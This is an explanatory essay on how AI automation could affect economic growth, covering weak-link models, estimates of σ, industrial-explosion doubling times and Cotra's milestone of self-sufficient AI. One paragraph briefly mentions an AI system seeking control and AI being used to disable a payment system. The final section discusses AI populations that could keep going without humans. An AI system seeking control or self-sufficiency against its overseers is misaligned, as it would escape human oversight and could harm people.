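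The formula for Y raises each task's output to the power (σ−1)/σ, averages the results, and raises that average to the power σ/(σ−1). When σ is 0.5, both powers are −1, so Y is the reciprocal of the average reciprocal. If half the tasks produce 1 unit each and the other half produce 3, the reciprocals, 1 and 1/3, average 2/3, so Y is 1.5. If the more productive half then improves without limit while the other half stays at 1, its reciprocals approach zero, the average approaches 1/2, and Y approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

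Every task is a weak link of this kind whenever σ is below one. As σ approaches 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, as with boilers and their installation. If σ is one or more, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited. It is hard to believe that unlimited software or haircuts would do that.

### How high the ceiling is

Suppose L workers start out spread evenly over equally important tasks, and each produces one unit. Every task then has an output of L, and so does the economy. Machines now take over a share β of the tasks and do them without limit, so those tasks add nothing to the average. If all the workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those gets L/(1 − β) workers, and

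Y = [(1 − β) × (L/(1 − β))^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)) = L × (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)).

Output can therefore increase by a factor of at most (1 − β)^(−1/(1−σ)). If machines take over half the tasks, the maximum is a factor of 2 as σ approaches 0 and 4 when σ is 0.5. If they take over 95 per cent, it is 20 as σ approaches 0 and 400 when σ is 0.5.

Much of that gain comes from workers moving from automated tasks to the remaining ones. If they can't do the remaining tasks, each of those tasks still has only L workers, and the ceiling drops to (1 − β)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

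| σ | Half of tasks automated, workers stuck | Half automated, workers move | 95% automated, workers stuck | 95% automated, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.7 | 5 | 10 | about 1,100 | about 22,000 |

When σ is near 0 and nobody can change jobs, automation adds almost nothing to total output, because the factories make more boilers than the existing engineers can fit. Real workers can change jobs, but not freely. An accountant can't become a heating engineer in a week, though one who follows an AI system's instructions might learn faster than an apprentice used to.

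Even the lower ceilings are high by historical standards. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) includes a chart showing that US income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year since the late nineteenth century. At that rate, it takes about 150 years to grow twentyfold. The formula leaves out limits on machines and energy, which may keep an economy below the ceiling. It also leaves out better tools and training, which can raise the ceiling by making people more productive at the tasks they keep.

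### Estimates of σ

The results in the table depend heavily on σ, which nobody has measured directly for the tasks AI may leave to people. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the best-known attempt to apply the model to AI, uses 0.3. It cites an average of 0.3, argued for in a review of studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines, and newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.7. In the paper's model, these estimates are upper bounds on σ, because they include firms' ability to automate more tasks, while σ describes an economy where the set of automated tasks is fixed.

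A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in US business fell from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3.0 per cent. If computing could easily have replaced other tasks, firms would have spent a growing share of their budgets on it as it became cheaper. The decline is good evidence that other work has limited the value of computing so far, especially since firms kept finding new uses for computers throughout the period. It is weaker evidence about AI that could do some of that other work.

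Jones and Tonetti then estimate how much unlimited AI would add to today's economy if nothing else changed. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US output. If AI could do unlimited amounts of every software task, total output would rise by about 2 per cent at a σ of 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent at a σ of 0.3. They assume that all cognitive labour earns half of wages, or a third of national income. Making that labour unlimited would raise output by less than a fifth at a σ of 0.3.

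That figure assumes the freed workers do nothing useful. If everyone earns the same, the freed workers are half the workforce, and they could double the labour in the remaining human tasks by moving to them. The model then gives a gain of about 48 per cent. If the economy also doubled the machines in the tasks it had already automated, output would be about 2.4 times as high. The small gain is therefore a fair estimate for the first months after such a breakthrough, but not for ten years later.

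### Dating automation with ChatGPT

Most of the paper is about past growth. Between 1950 and 2023, output in US private business grew 1.2 percentage points a year faster than the growth of labour and capital can explain. Economists call this extra growth total factor productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how much of it came from automation, but no statistics record when machines took over each task.

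They instead had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today, such as installing windscreens in car factories. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023, which means they took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks each year.

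In this model, switching a task to machines adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches as soon as machines become as cheap as workers. Productivity rises later, as the machines keep improving. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people got better at theirs. Multiplying 3.6 by capital's share of income, which averaged 35 per cent, gives a contribution of about 1.3 points a year, which accounts for all of the productivity growth.

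To get this estimate, Jones and Tonetti had to assume that the tasks firms automate next take at least as much labour as the average task people still do. They defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the idea that machines are good at what people find hard. If so, machines will first take over the tasks that people do slowly, which use a lot of labour. The argument fits calculation well, but Moravec's paradox has many exceptions, and they say that future research could test the assumption.

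They then imagine that automation had stopped spreading to new tasks in 1950. Machines would have kept improving, but only at the third of tasks they already did. People would still have been doing the other two thirds, with hardly any improvement, so at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened.

The result depends heavily on σ and on ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. If σ is 0.1, the loss is at least 57 per cent. If it is 0.5, the loss is 134 per cent, meaning that productivity would have fallen. If ChatGPT overstated the pace twofold, machines' estimated advantage over people nearly vanishes, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth. Jones and Tonetti's January draft put the loss at "essentially all" of the growth and described the ChatGPT estimates as the main weakness in the results. *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus'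 Academy's summary of their February talk, attributes "around half" of past economic growth to automation, perhaps by a different definition. Spreading machines to new tasks plausibly mattered more than improving the machines already in use, but the 87 per cent figure is too sensitive to these assumptions to use as a measurement. It also can't serve as evidence for weak links, since the calculation assumes them.

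### Two projections

To project future output, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again.

If automation continues at the pace of US business since 1950, growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. For about 75 years, growth is almost the same whether machines eventually do every task or people keep 3 per cent of them for ever. After that, full automation makes growth explode. If people keep the 3 per cent, growth eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year, which is Jones and Tonetti's guess at how fast people improve at their own tasks. Nearly all income then goes to workers, because only their work is still scarce.

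In the other projection, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No economy can have infinite income, so the result means that growth speeds up until the model no longer applies.

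The numbers have continued to change. Jones's slides from May 2026 show growth reaching 13 per cent in the fast projection. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog critique from July, says growth reaches that rate in 2040 and gives σ as 0.2, which suggests that it is based on a later draft than March's.

In the March draft, whether growth eventually explodes depends roughly on

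Φ = (h + x/(1 − σ))/G,

where h is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is the share of their remaining tasks that machines take over each year, and G is the growth of total output. Growth explodes if Φ is above one. The historical pattern gives (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, which is just under one, while the computer industry's pace gives about two. If σ were 0.5 and the other numbers stayed the same, the historical pattern would give 1.3, so a modest change in σ would be enough to tip it into explosive growth. By the paper's rough formula for timing, though, the explosion would still be more than 150 years away. For anyone interested in this century, the pace of automation matters much more than which side of the threshold the economy is on.

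In Jones and Tonetti's fast projection, machines start by taking over only about 4 per cent of people's remaining tasks a year. The rate would be about 7 per cent if AI and robots took over half of what people now do within ten years. Jones and Tonetti describe their two projections as extremes, but the fast one is extreme only compared with past automation.

### Wages that rise and then fall

The ceiling formula treats every task alike. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, instead divide the economy into an intelligence sector for cognitive work and a physical sector for the rest. Each sector has its own kind of capital, and workers move freely between them. Firms automate the intelligence sector first because AI gets cheaper much faster than buildings and machinery do.

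Total output requires both sectors, so each increase in intelligence adds less than the last. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, their short account of the model, compares the economy to a baseball player who becomes infinitely clever but still can't reach every ball.

Automation then affects wages in two ways. When AI makes intelligence cheaper, physical work becomes more valuable, as when better marketing fills a restaurant and its cooks have more to do. But people who lose office jobs also look for physical work, and if the number of cooks doubles while the number of stoves stays the same, an extra cook adds little. In Kording and Marinescu's baseline simulation, wages rise at first because the first effect is stronger, then fall as the second overtakes it. The ceiling formula shows no such fall because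 it assumes that workers who move stay as productive as before, no matter how many others move.

The fall in wages isn't inevitable in Kording and Marinescu's model. If the stock of AI doubles every six months, wages keep rising while AI takes over the intelligence sector, and level off some time after it has finished. If AI grows more slowly and virtual products can easily replace physical ones, wages rise and then fall, as in the baseline, but may later grow without limit. They call several parameter values illustrative, so the baseline is a possibility rather than a forecast.

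In the model, automation can lower wages only if the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls. That makes the share a useful warning sign, although a fall doesn't guarantee lower wages. The model also implies that investment in physical capital would protect wages, because workers who move into physical jobs would have equipment to use.

One reader of the short account objects that enough intelligence could also expand the physical sector quickly, by designing robots and the factories to build them. The model leaves this possibility open but doesn't include it. It assumes that physical capital grows slowly, which is reasonable as long as people build the factories.

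### Moravec's paradox as a cost

In the economist Pascual Restrepo's model, AGI can do any task given enough computing power, and workers' share of income shrinks towards zero as computing power grows. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds the assumption that physical tasks take far more computing power than cognitive ones. If even one essential physical task would take an infinite amount, workers keep a fixed share of income permanently. If it would take a very large but finite amount, they keep that share until enough computing power is available.

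In Bara's example, replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ calculations and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹. With computing growing by 22 per cent a year, machines take over the cognitive work after about 12 years and the physical work after about 92.

The 80-year gap depends on that growth rate. Computing power has to double about 23 times to grow by a factor of ten million. If it doubled every six months, the pace Körding and Marinescu quote for the resources used in AI, that would take under 12 years. The factor of ten million is also a rough guess, and robots in 2026 seem to lack training data and a sense of touch more than computing power. Bara's note mainly shows that a large but finite computing requirement only delays automation. It is little help in judging whether output has a ceiling, because its main results use a σ of one, at which cognitive work alone can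 make output grow without limit.

### Explosive growth despite bottlenecks

Economists who expect faster growth use similar models. Trammell and Korinek (2023) review many of them in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would greatly raise growth even without automated research. The same holds in Jones and Tonetti's own model, because output becomes proportional to the stock of machines once no essential task needs a person.

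Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) focus on research in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* New ideas get harder to find as a field matures, which normally slows growth. In their model, two feedback loops can overcome this. Advances in one area of research speed up the others, and higher output pays for more research. They simulate an economy that fully automates software research but only 5 per cent of tasks elsewhere, with parameters based on trends in AI progress. In the simulation, growth becomes explosive and output heads for infinity within six years.

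Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks slow growth, but find that it still explodes if automation reaches new tasks fast enough. Jones and Tonetti find that unlimited software would make the United States about 2 per cent richer. These findings seem to conflict because the 2 per cent counts only what software contributes to production today, while Davidson and colleagues count the research that better software makes possible. Davidson and colleagues also fit their model to recent AI progress, whereas Jones and Tonetti use decades of data on American automation.

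Their simulation makes the strong assumption that software research has no weak links from the start. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites work by the economist Benjamin Jones showing that research steps which are hard to improve can limit what AI adds to research. If people still had to do one essential research task in 20, the ceiling formula would apply to research too, and the feedback would weaken once research neared that ceiling. The six years are therefore best read as what could happen if software research needs neither human judgement nor much extra hardware.

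### What the two sides dispute

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the gap between the two groups' forecasts largely to economists' belief that weak links are a serious constraint. Jones writes in his slides that making 17 links out of 20 infinitely strong can have only modest effects. Damon Binder, who argues for rapid growth, writes that the economy could still grow 20-fold if one task in 20 remained manual.

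Both can be right. With 17 of 20 tasks automated and a σ of 0.3, output can grow at most 2.3-fold if the freed workers are stuck and 15-fold if they can move to the remaining tasks. Binder's 20-fold growth is the ceiling when 19 of 20 tasks are automated, σ is near zero and everyone moves to the last task. His remark is therefore cautious about substitution, since a σ near zero is the least favourable for growth, but optimistic about workers, since the same σ would allow no growth if nobody could move. It also doesn't indicate how long that growth would take.

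Most of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because it expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030. On this view, σ would then matter little, because the scarce inputs would be energy and materials rather than human labour. The reasoning is valid, but the 2030 date depends on AI progressing as rapidly at physical tasks as it has at cognitive ones. Figure's robots failed in nearly half of their attempts in a trial in unfamiliar homes, so 2030 looks early for reliable general-purpose robots.

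The critique's better point is that tasks can limit measured output without limiting industrial production. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include calming a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. People value all three, so these tasks may well limit the growth of total output as economists measure it, but none is needed to make steel, chips or robots. Cost disease could therefore keep measured growth fairly low while industrial production grew very quickly, with care and teaching taking a growing share of spending.

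An AI system seeking control would have even less need for most of the tasks on that list. In the working paper behind the slides, Jones also argues that weak links may bring harm sooner while delaying the benefits, because damaging one link can be enough to stop the whole chain. Someone using AI to disable a payment system, for example, wouldn't first have to automate nursing or construction.

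## How fast a fully automated industry could grow

If machines could do all the work of making steel, chips and robots, industry could expand without more human workers, even if people still ran kindergartens and nursed patients. Physical production might then grow faster and faster as robots built more robots and factories, a process called an industrial explosion.

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides AI-driven industrial growth into three stages. First, people do physical work under an AI system's direction. Then robot factories build more robot factories, and eventually microscopic machines do most of the building. Davidson and Hadshar describe the note as rough. Damon Binder's later and much more detailed work uses US industrial data to calculate how fast automated factories could multiply.

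### People working on AI instructions

AI-directed human labour could raise output before there are any good robots. A former accountant, for example, could replace a boiler while an AI system watched through a phone camera. The same system could also plan the heating firm's work and coordinate thousands of people on a large project. Davidson and Hadshar argue that this could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply three factors:

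| Source of the gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run firms | about 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 | People whose office work AI has taken over move to physical jobs |

The product is 12, rounded to ten. The factors probably overlap, since some firms do well because they employ good workers. Binder uses a much smaller gain from management in Part 3 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A factory near the top of its industry gets about 50 per cent more output than the average one from the same inputs, and he attributes only about a third of the spread between factories to things AI could supply, such as better management. That would reduce the factor for better-run firms from 3 to about 1.2,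 and the total to about five. The two figures may measure productivity differently, but the gap shows how uncertain the tenfold estimate is.

Doubling the number of manual workers also won't double output if they share the same cranes and ovens, unless the added workers use them on a night shift. The closest test so far of AI directing people's work, the trial with novices in a biology laboratory, found no clear benefit, though it used models from mid-2025.

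### Robots that pay for more robots

People can only work so efficiently, so further growth would require machines that replace them. Factories that make parts and machines for one another could together reproduce everything in their network, without any single robot having to copy itself.

The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Davidson and Hadshar think automated factories could double it in about a year with today's physical technology, if AI could control robots as well as people control their bodies. One of their two estimates compares what factories produce with what the factories are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added value equal to about half the value of its physical capital, which suggests that the capital could reproduce itself in two years. This estimate ignores labour costs and the time needed to build a factory. But they think that running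 the factories day and night would make up for the labour costs, and that AI management could make the factories two to four times as productive.

The other estimate starts from how quickly a single robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three shifts at twice the average worker's pace would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But to double the robot population that quickly, firms would have to build new factories in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to one or two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI would do the office work cheaply.

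A doubling time of one year is the optimistic end of what this evidence supports. The factory robots at ZhaoFeng work at about 40 per cent of a person's pace, and Davidson and Hadshar conclude in their appendix that the first doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades".

### Learning curves and smaller machines

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be quicker, because goods usually get cheaper as firms gain experience in making them. Across the economy, costs halve after production has doubled about three times. Halving costs takes between one and ten doublings in chemicals, but only a fifth of a doubling in computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar guess that it will take one to five doublings for robots.

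If robots and factories cost half as much to build, the same output can build twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling of production takes a year and costs halve after every three doublings, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. Production is then 512 times its starting level after five and a quarter years. This pattern can't continue indefinitely, because production would grow without limit within six years.

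Davidson and Hadshar use animal populations to estimate the limit on how fast robots could multiply. They suggest that the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. They also estimate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots, about a billion times the number built by 2025.

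Construction time could slow the acceleration much sooner. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* includes a simple model in which new capital starts work only after a delay. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = a·e^(−gL),

where a is how much new capital each unit of existing capital produces in a year, and L is the delay in years. If a is 0.7 and there is no delay, capital doubles in a year. Making it a hundred times cheaper would cut that to less than four days. With a delay of six months, the same improvement cuts the doubling time from about 16 months to seven weeks. Cheap robots would therefore bring weekly doublings only if factories also went up much faster.

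The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that research has become much less productive, which would undercut forecasts that depend on self-reinforcing research. This matters for the learning curves because research is part of why costs fall. But Davidson and Hadshar took their figure for the whole economy from a study of this decline, so they have partly allowed for it.

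Their last stage, nanotechnology, relies on smaller things being quicker to build. A bacterium can copy itself in hours partly because it has a large surface area for its weight through which to absorb materials. One engineer who commented on Binder's series estimates that a self-reproducing machine shop, scaled down fivefold, could double in about five weeks and later build full-sized goods, but acknowledges that ovens and electric motors don't speed up in this way. Fruit flies show that something with a brain can reproduce in days, but they can't make industrial goods such as turbines. Nobody has built a machine that can reproduce itself and also make the range of goods an economy needs.

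### Recipes for 402 industries

Binder's main estimate uses only existing production methods. It starts from input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other. Aluminium smelters, for example, buy electricity, ore and machining. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017. Combined with data on each industry's buildings and equipment, they list the inputs needed to make everything in the economy, including the machines used in production. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow.

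In an invented example, an economy has 50 furnaces and 50 machine tools. Each furnace makes 4 tonnes of steel a year, and each tool turns 4 tonnes of steel a year into two new machines, which can be furnaces or tools. The furnaces make 200 tonnes of steel in a year, and the tools use all of it to build 100 machines. If half of those are furnaces and half are tools, the economy has doubled in a year and can do so again. With any other mix of furnaces and tools, some steel or some tools would be left idle, and growth would be slower.

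In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does the same for 398 of the industries, plus two new ones that supply robots and computing. If x lists each industry's yearly output, then

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the goods it uses up, D gives the replacements for equipment that wears out, and B gives the equipment and buildings it needs. All output is used up in production, replaces worn-out equipment, or adds capacity, so nothing is left for consumers. Von Neumann's maximum growth rate is the only rate g that satisfies this equation with every industry producing something. The doubling time is 0.69/g.

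### Doubling in about a year

Binder starts with free labour and then adds costs and delays one at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times.

| Assumption added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
| Paying for robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 16 months | 12 months |
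| Construction and delivery delays | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 36 months | 26 months |

US output currently takes decades to double, mostly because little of it is reinvested in expanding production. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would make little sense today because there wouldn't be enough workers to run them.

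The last row uses a standard economic formula for how much people would choose to save. In his August 2026 essay, Binder gives a simpler estimate of 20 months for the doubling time if owners reinvest half of all output. Results for other rich countries are similar, although a coarser version of the calculation gives Germany a doubling time of nearly two years even with free labour.

### Why the start would be slower

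These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Suppose the invented economy starts with 90 furnaces and only 10 machine tools. The tools can use just 40 of the 360 tonnes of steel, and the rest goes into consumer goods. The quickest way to grow is to build only machine tools until there are enough.

| Year | Furnaces | Machine tools | Steel made |
|---|---|---|---|
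| 1 | 90 | 10 | 360 tonnes |
| 2 | 90 | 30 | 360 tonnes |
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 360 tonnes |
| 4 | 180 | 180 | 720 tonnes |

The number of tools triples each year at first, while steel production doesn't grow until the fourth year. From then on, everything doubles every year.

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds a similar pattern for the United States, using 71 broader industries and keeping consumption at or above today's level. Machinery makes up about 1 per cent of output now but 17 per cent in the fastest-growing mix. Machinery and metal production can both double within months. Electricity and other utilities grow most slowly, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment. With plants running day and night, utilities take 2.4 years to double if new capital works immediately, and about four years with realistic construction times. If half of output goes to investment,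 the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next takes 2.3.

The robot population passes 20 million after about four years and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. By comparison, makers shipped 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026. Converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because people are using most of them and houses are poorly suited to manufacturing.

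Because growth compounds, starting with a much smaller investment delays it by only a few years. In a simpler version of the model, putting 13 per cent of national income into automated industry doubles total output in about five years, and putting in 0.1 per cent doubles it in about twelve.

These periods begin only when machines can do every industrial job. The model also assumes a planner who always makes the best investment for long-run growth, whereas real investors would make mistakes and take time to move their money. A reader of Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* argues that an AI system might replace prices in calculating what to produce, but that learning what people want would be much harder. This difficulty matters less for machine tools than for restaurants. Binder accepts that early delays could be longer than he assumes, but adds that some of the shift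 towards automated industry will probably have happened before AGI arrives. Four years is a reasonable estimate for the first doubling of electricity if investors respond quickly, but it is too short if they first want to see the robots work for a few years.

### Whether AI could do every industrial job

The largest assumption is that AI can replace everyone in heavy industry. Binder argues that a system able to do every remote job could also control a robot, because some remote work requires spatial reasoning and quick reactions. Since the late 1940s, people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work, including handling radioactive material. Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook, which has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

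This is good evidence that crude hands can do a lot when a person controls them, but weaker evidence about what AI could do with them. Someone with a hook can still feel its cable pull, and GPT-6 Astra usually failed to fit a puzzle piece into its slot, though it is very capable at remote work.

Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thinks Binder's analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Binder partly agrees. He writes in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) gave about even odds that this century would see widespread automation followed by growth above 30 per cent a year (doubling every year would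 be 100 per cent).

### The know-how behind the recipes

Input-output tables record a steel mill's spending on ore, electricity and wages, but not what its workers knew. If robots can't handle a batch of ore that behaves oddly, the mill will get less steel from the same inputs than the 2017 figures imply. The calculation is most vulnerable to this error for the small suppliers that chipmaking relies on.

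Binder thinks the 2017 recipes are too pessimistic for a different reason. Firms chose them when labour was expensive, so they use a lot of equipment to save on workers. A 1947 mill might employ fifty people where a modern one employs five, but it needs much less machinery. If cheap robots did the work, the older design would be the better choice. Automated firms could also do without offices and build cheap equipment that wears out quickly, because in a fast-growing economy a machine designed to last 30 years would be a tiny part of the total for most of its life. Binder estimates that such changes together would give a doubling time of four to eight months.

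The saving on offices is convincing because robots don't need them, but the older recipes are much more doubtful. Binder found only 97 industries whose products are similar enough to compare across the decades. The fifty workers in the old mill also used skill to do some of what machinery does now, and most of them have died. An AI system would have to rediscover much of that skill, at least where nobody wrote it down.

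### The cost of robots and chips

Binder assumes a $30,000 robot that works almost all the time and replaces about four full-time workers. At ZhaoFeng's pace, and with 80 per cent uptime, it would replace about 1.4, so the same work would cost roughly three times as much. But even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, he finds that output would still double in about 18 months with plants running day and night.

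The amount of computing needed is less certain. Binder's central estimate is that one $425,000 server could do the thinking of about 130 workers. He bases this on a study of how much computation would match a human brain, but the study's plausible range extends to about a hundred times the amount he uses. At that upper end, a server would replace little more than one worker. Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but he expects such costs to fall quickly.

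Some readers doubt that any amount of money could buy enough chips. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thinks that doubling the output of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle, because the industry is complex and its equipment takes a long time to make. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more capacity in advance can make up for long lead times. He admits that he hasn't studied the problem in detail and that it might not show up in the tables if they group chipmaking into a larger industry. Another reader suggests using older types of chip, which are easier to make in large numbers.

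The objection is much stronger for the first few years than for a mature automated economy. An economy that has been growing rapidly for a while will have expanded its chip industry along with the rest, but today's economy has to start with the few machines that can print advanced chips. Binder also treats the US economy as closed, so his calculation assumes the country could make the advanced chips it now imports.

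### Sites, permits and machine tools

Long construction times slow growth in Binder's model, but output still doubles in about 18 months even if each new structure stands idle for two years and each piece of equipment for six months. His main case assumes an average of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Most factories take one or two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so the physical work can be done in about six months.

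The detailed delay data in Part 3 of Binder's series exclude regulatory time, because he assumes that AGI eliminates it entirely. He also leaves out the years-long queues for transformers and turbines, because they reflect how many orders are waiting rather than how long each machine takes to build. Leaving out the queues is reasonable for an economy that has already expanded its turbine factories, but a firm that wants to power a robot factory next year still has to wait in them.

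States competing for factories should eventually provide sites for them, as Binder expects, but competition would help less with power lines, which have to cross particular people's land. Even a few delays like the SunZia line's 17 years could add years to the first doubling of electricity supply.

### Oil, sunlight and copper

Oil is the resource most likely to run short. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable supply, and Binder calculates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Firms could turn coal or gas into liquid fuel, as one reader points out, but burning that much coal would be disastrous for the climate.

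An economy that avoided fossil fuels would grow more slowly. Binder's doubling time, assuming plants run day and night and there are no construction delays, rises from 11 months to about 17 with nuclear power and 18 with solar panels and four hours of batteries. He agreed with a reader that four hours of storage is not nearly enough. The third row of the earlier table, whose only adjustment is to double the capital needed for mining and fuel, is therefore too optimistic for a fully electric economy. In his August essay, Binder wrote that doubling times would be "closer to two years than one".

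A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that a solar-powered economy's growth is limited by how long a panel takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. For present silicon panels, this is about a year. Another reader replied that no law of physics requires a year, since some plants, such as duckweed, can double in a day or two.

In Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how quickly a solar power system could generate as much energy as it took to build. His design lasts one year instead of 25, with very thin panels and as little other material as possible. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines included, this takes about ten days. After he allows for the factories that build the system, the energy supply could double in about two weeks. The design depends on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and Binder thinks robots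 and chips might be harder to multiply that fast. His calculation gives reason to doubt that energy permanently limits growth to one doubling a year, but it doesn't show that the rest of industry could grow faster.

Minerals matter less, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output. Copper is one of the harder cases. The average ore has fallen from about 2 per cent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent now. In an economy ten times as large, miners would be working ore with about 0.15 per cent copper and would need roughly 3.3 times as much equipment to extract each tonne. Below about 0.1 per cent, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take at least a hundred times as much energy. Most electrical equipment could use aluminium instead, which is far more abundant but makes motors and transformers about 1.3 times as large. One reader also worries about gold, which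 electronics needs and which would be extremely expensive to extract from common rock.

Tenfold growth takes just over three doublings, so an industry would get to these poor ores within a few years of reaching Binder's growth rate. By then it would need substitutes for oil, copper and some other metals.

### Whether owners would reinvest

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asks who would buy all the output, since nobody wants a new car every other day. Another replies that machines can build more machines without any customers, and that governments in an arms race could always use more output. The first reader accepts that this could happen but doesn't see why an economy would normally develop that way.

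People would have a use for the output of the first few doublings. According to Binder, giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But many people might be unable to pay for it, because they would have lost their wages. If the owners of the machines had few customers and no rivals, they might stop building long before output had grown tenfold.

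Binder expects rivalry between countries to prevent that. Suppose two equally large countries could each grow at his maximum rate. If one reinvested everything and the other reinvested half, the first would produce about twice as much after two years. Governments that care about military power would find such a gap hard to accept. But they could agree to limit the build-out, and large factories and power stations are difficult to hide from inspectors.

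The share of output that owners reinvest affects the slow start less than it affects later growth. In Binder's transition model, investing more than about 70 per cent of output brings no further gain, because the factories that make machinery can't expand any faster. Investing 30 per cent, with a one-year construction delay, still doubles electricity within seven years. Americans already save nearly a third as much as that 70 per cent, so a fairly ordinary investment boom could start the process if the machines could do the work.

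## Whether AI could sustain itself without people

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes self-sufficiency as a milestone. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself until it reached hard physical limits, even if every human suddenly died. The population includes the AI systems and everything they run on, such as chips, power stations, factories and the robots that maintain them. Rapid growth isn't enough to meet this definition, because an industry could double every year while still relying on people for one small but essential job, and it would soon stop if they disappeared.

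Ajeya Cotra thinks such a population might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. In a debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk, Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance of existing within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20 per cent.

### What counts as self-sufficient

AGI could arrive long before self-sufficient AI, while people still ran the power stations. Self-sufficiency also depends on how widely people have deployed AI. An AI system that could in principle run every mine and power station through robots would probably fail Cotra's test if people still ran them and there were few robots. She considers this an advantage of the definition, since she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it. She doubts that rules, habits or physical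 bottlenecks would delay automation in this industry by more than a couple of years, partly because AI companies could take over the work of slow suppliers. Such a short delay is plausible for chip design, but much less so for a copper mine or a power grid, where permits and construction can take many years.

A self-sufficient AI population could still be worse than people at most industrial work. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, describes three levels of automation in a sector. At adequacy, output no longer falls to zero when people leave. Farming has not reached this level, because tractors raise harvests enormously but would stand idle if nobody worked on farms. At parity, removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people. At supremacy, output would rise if the people left, as when a chess computer plays better without a human partner.

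Bare self-sufficiency in producing AI, including chips and electricity, requires slightly more than adequacy and much less than supremacy. At adequacy, machines working alone might make 1,000 chips a year while 100,000 wore out, so the AI population would shrink.

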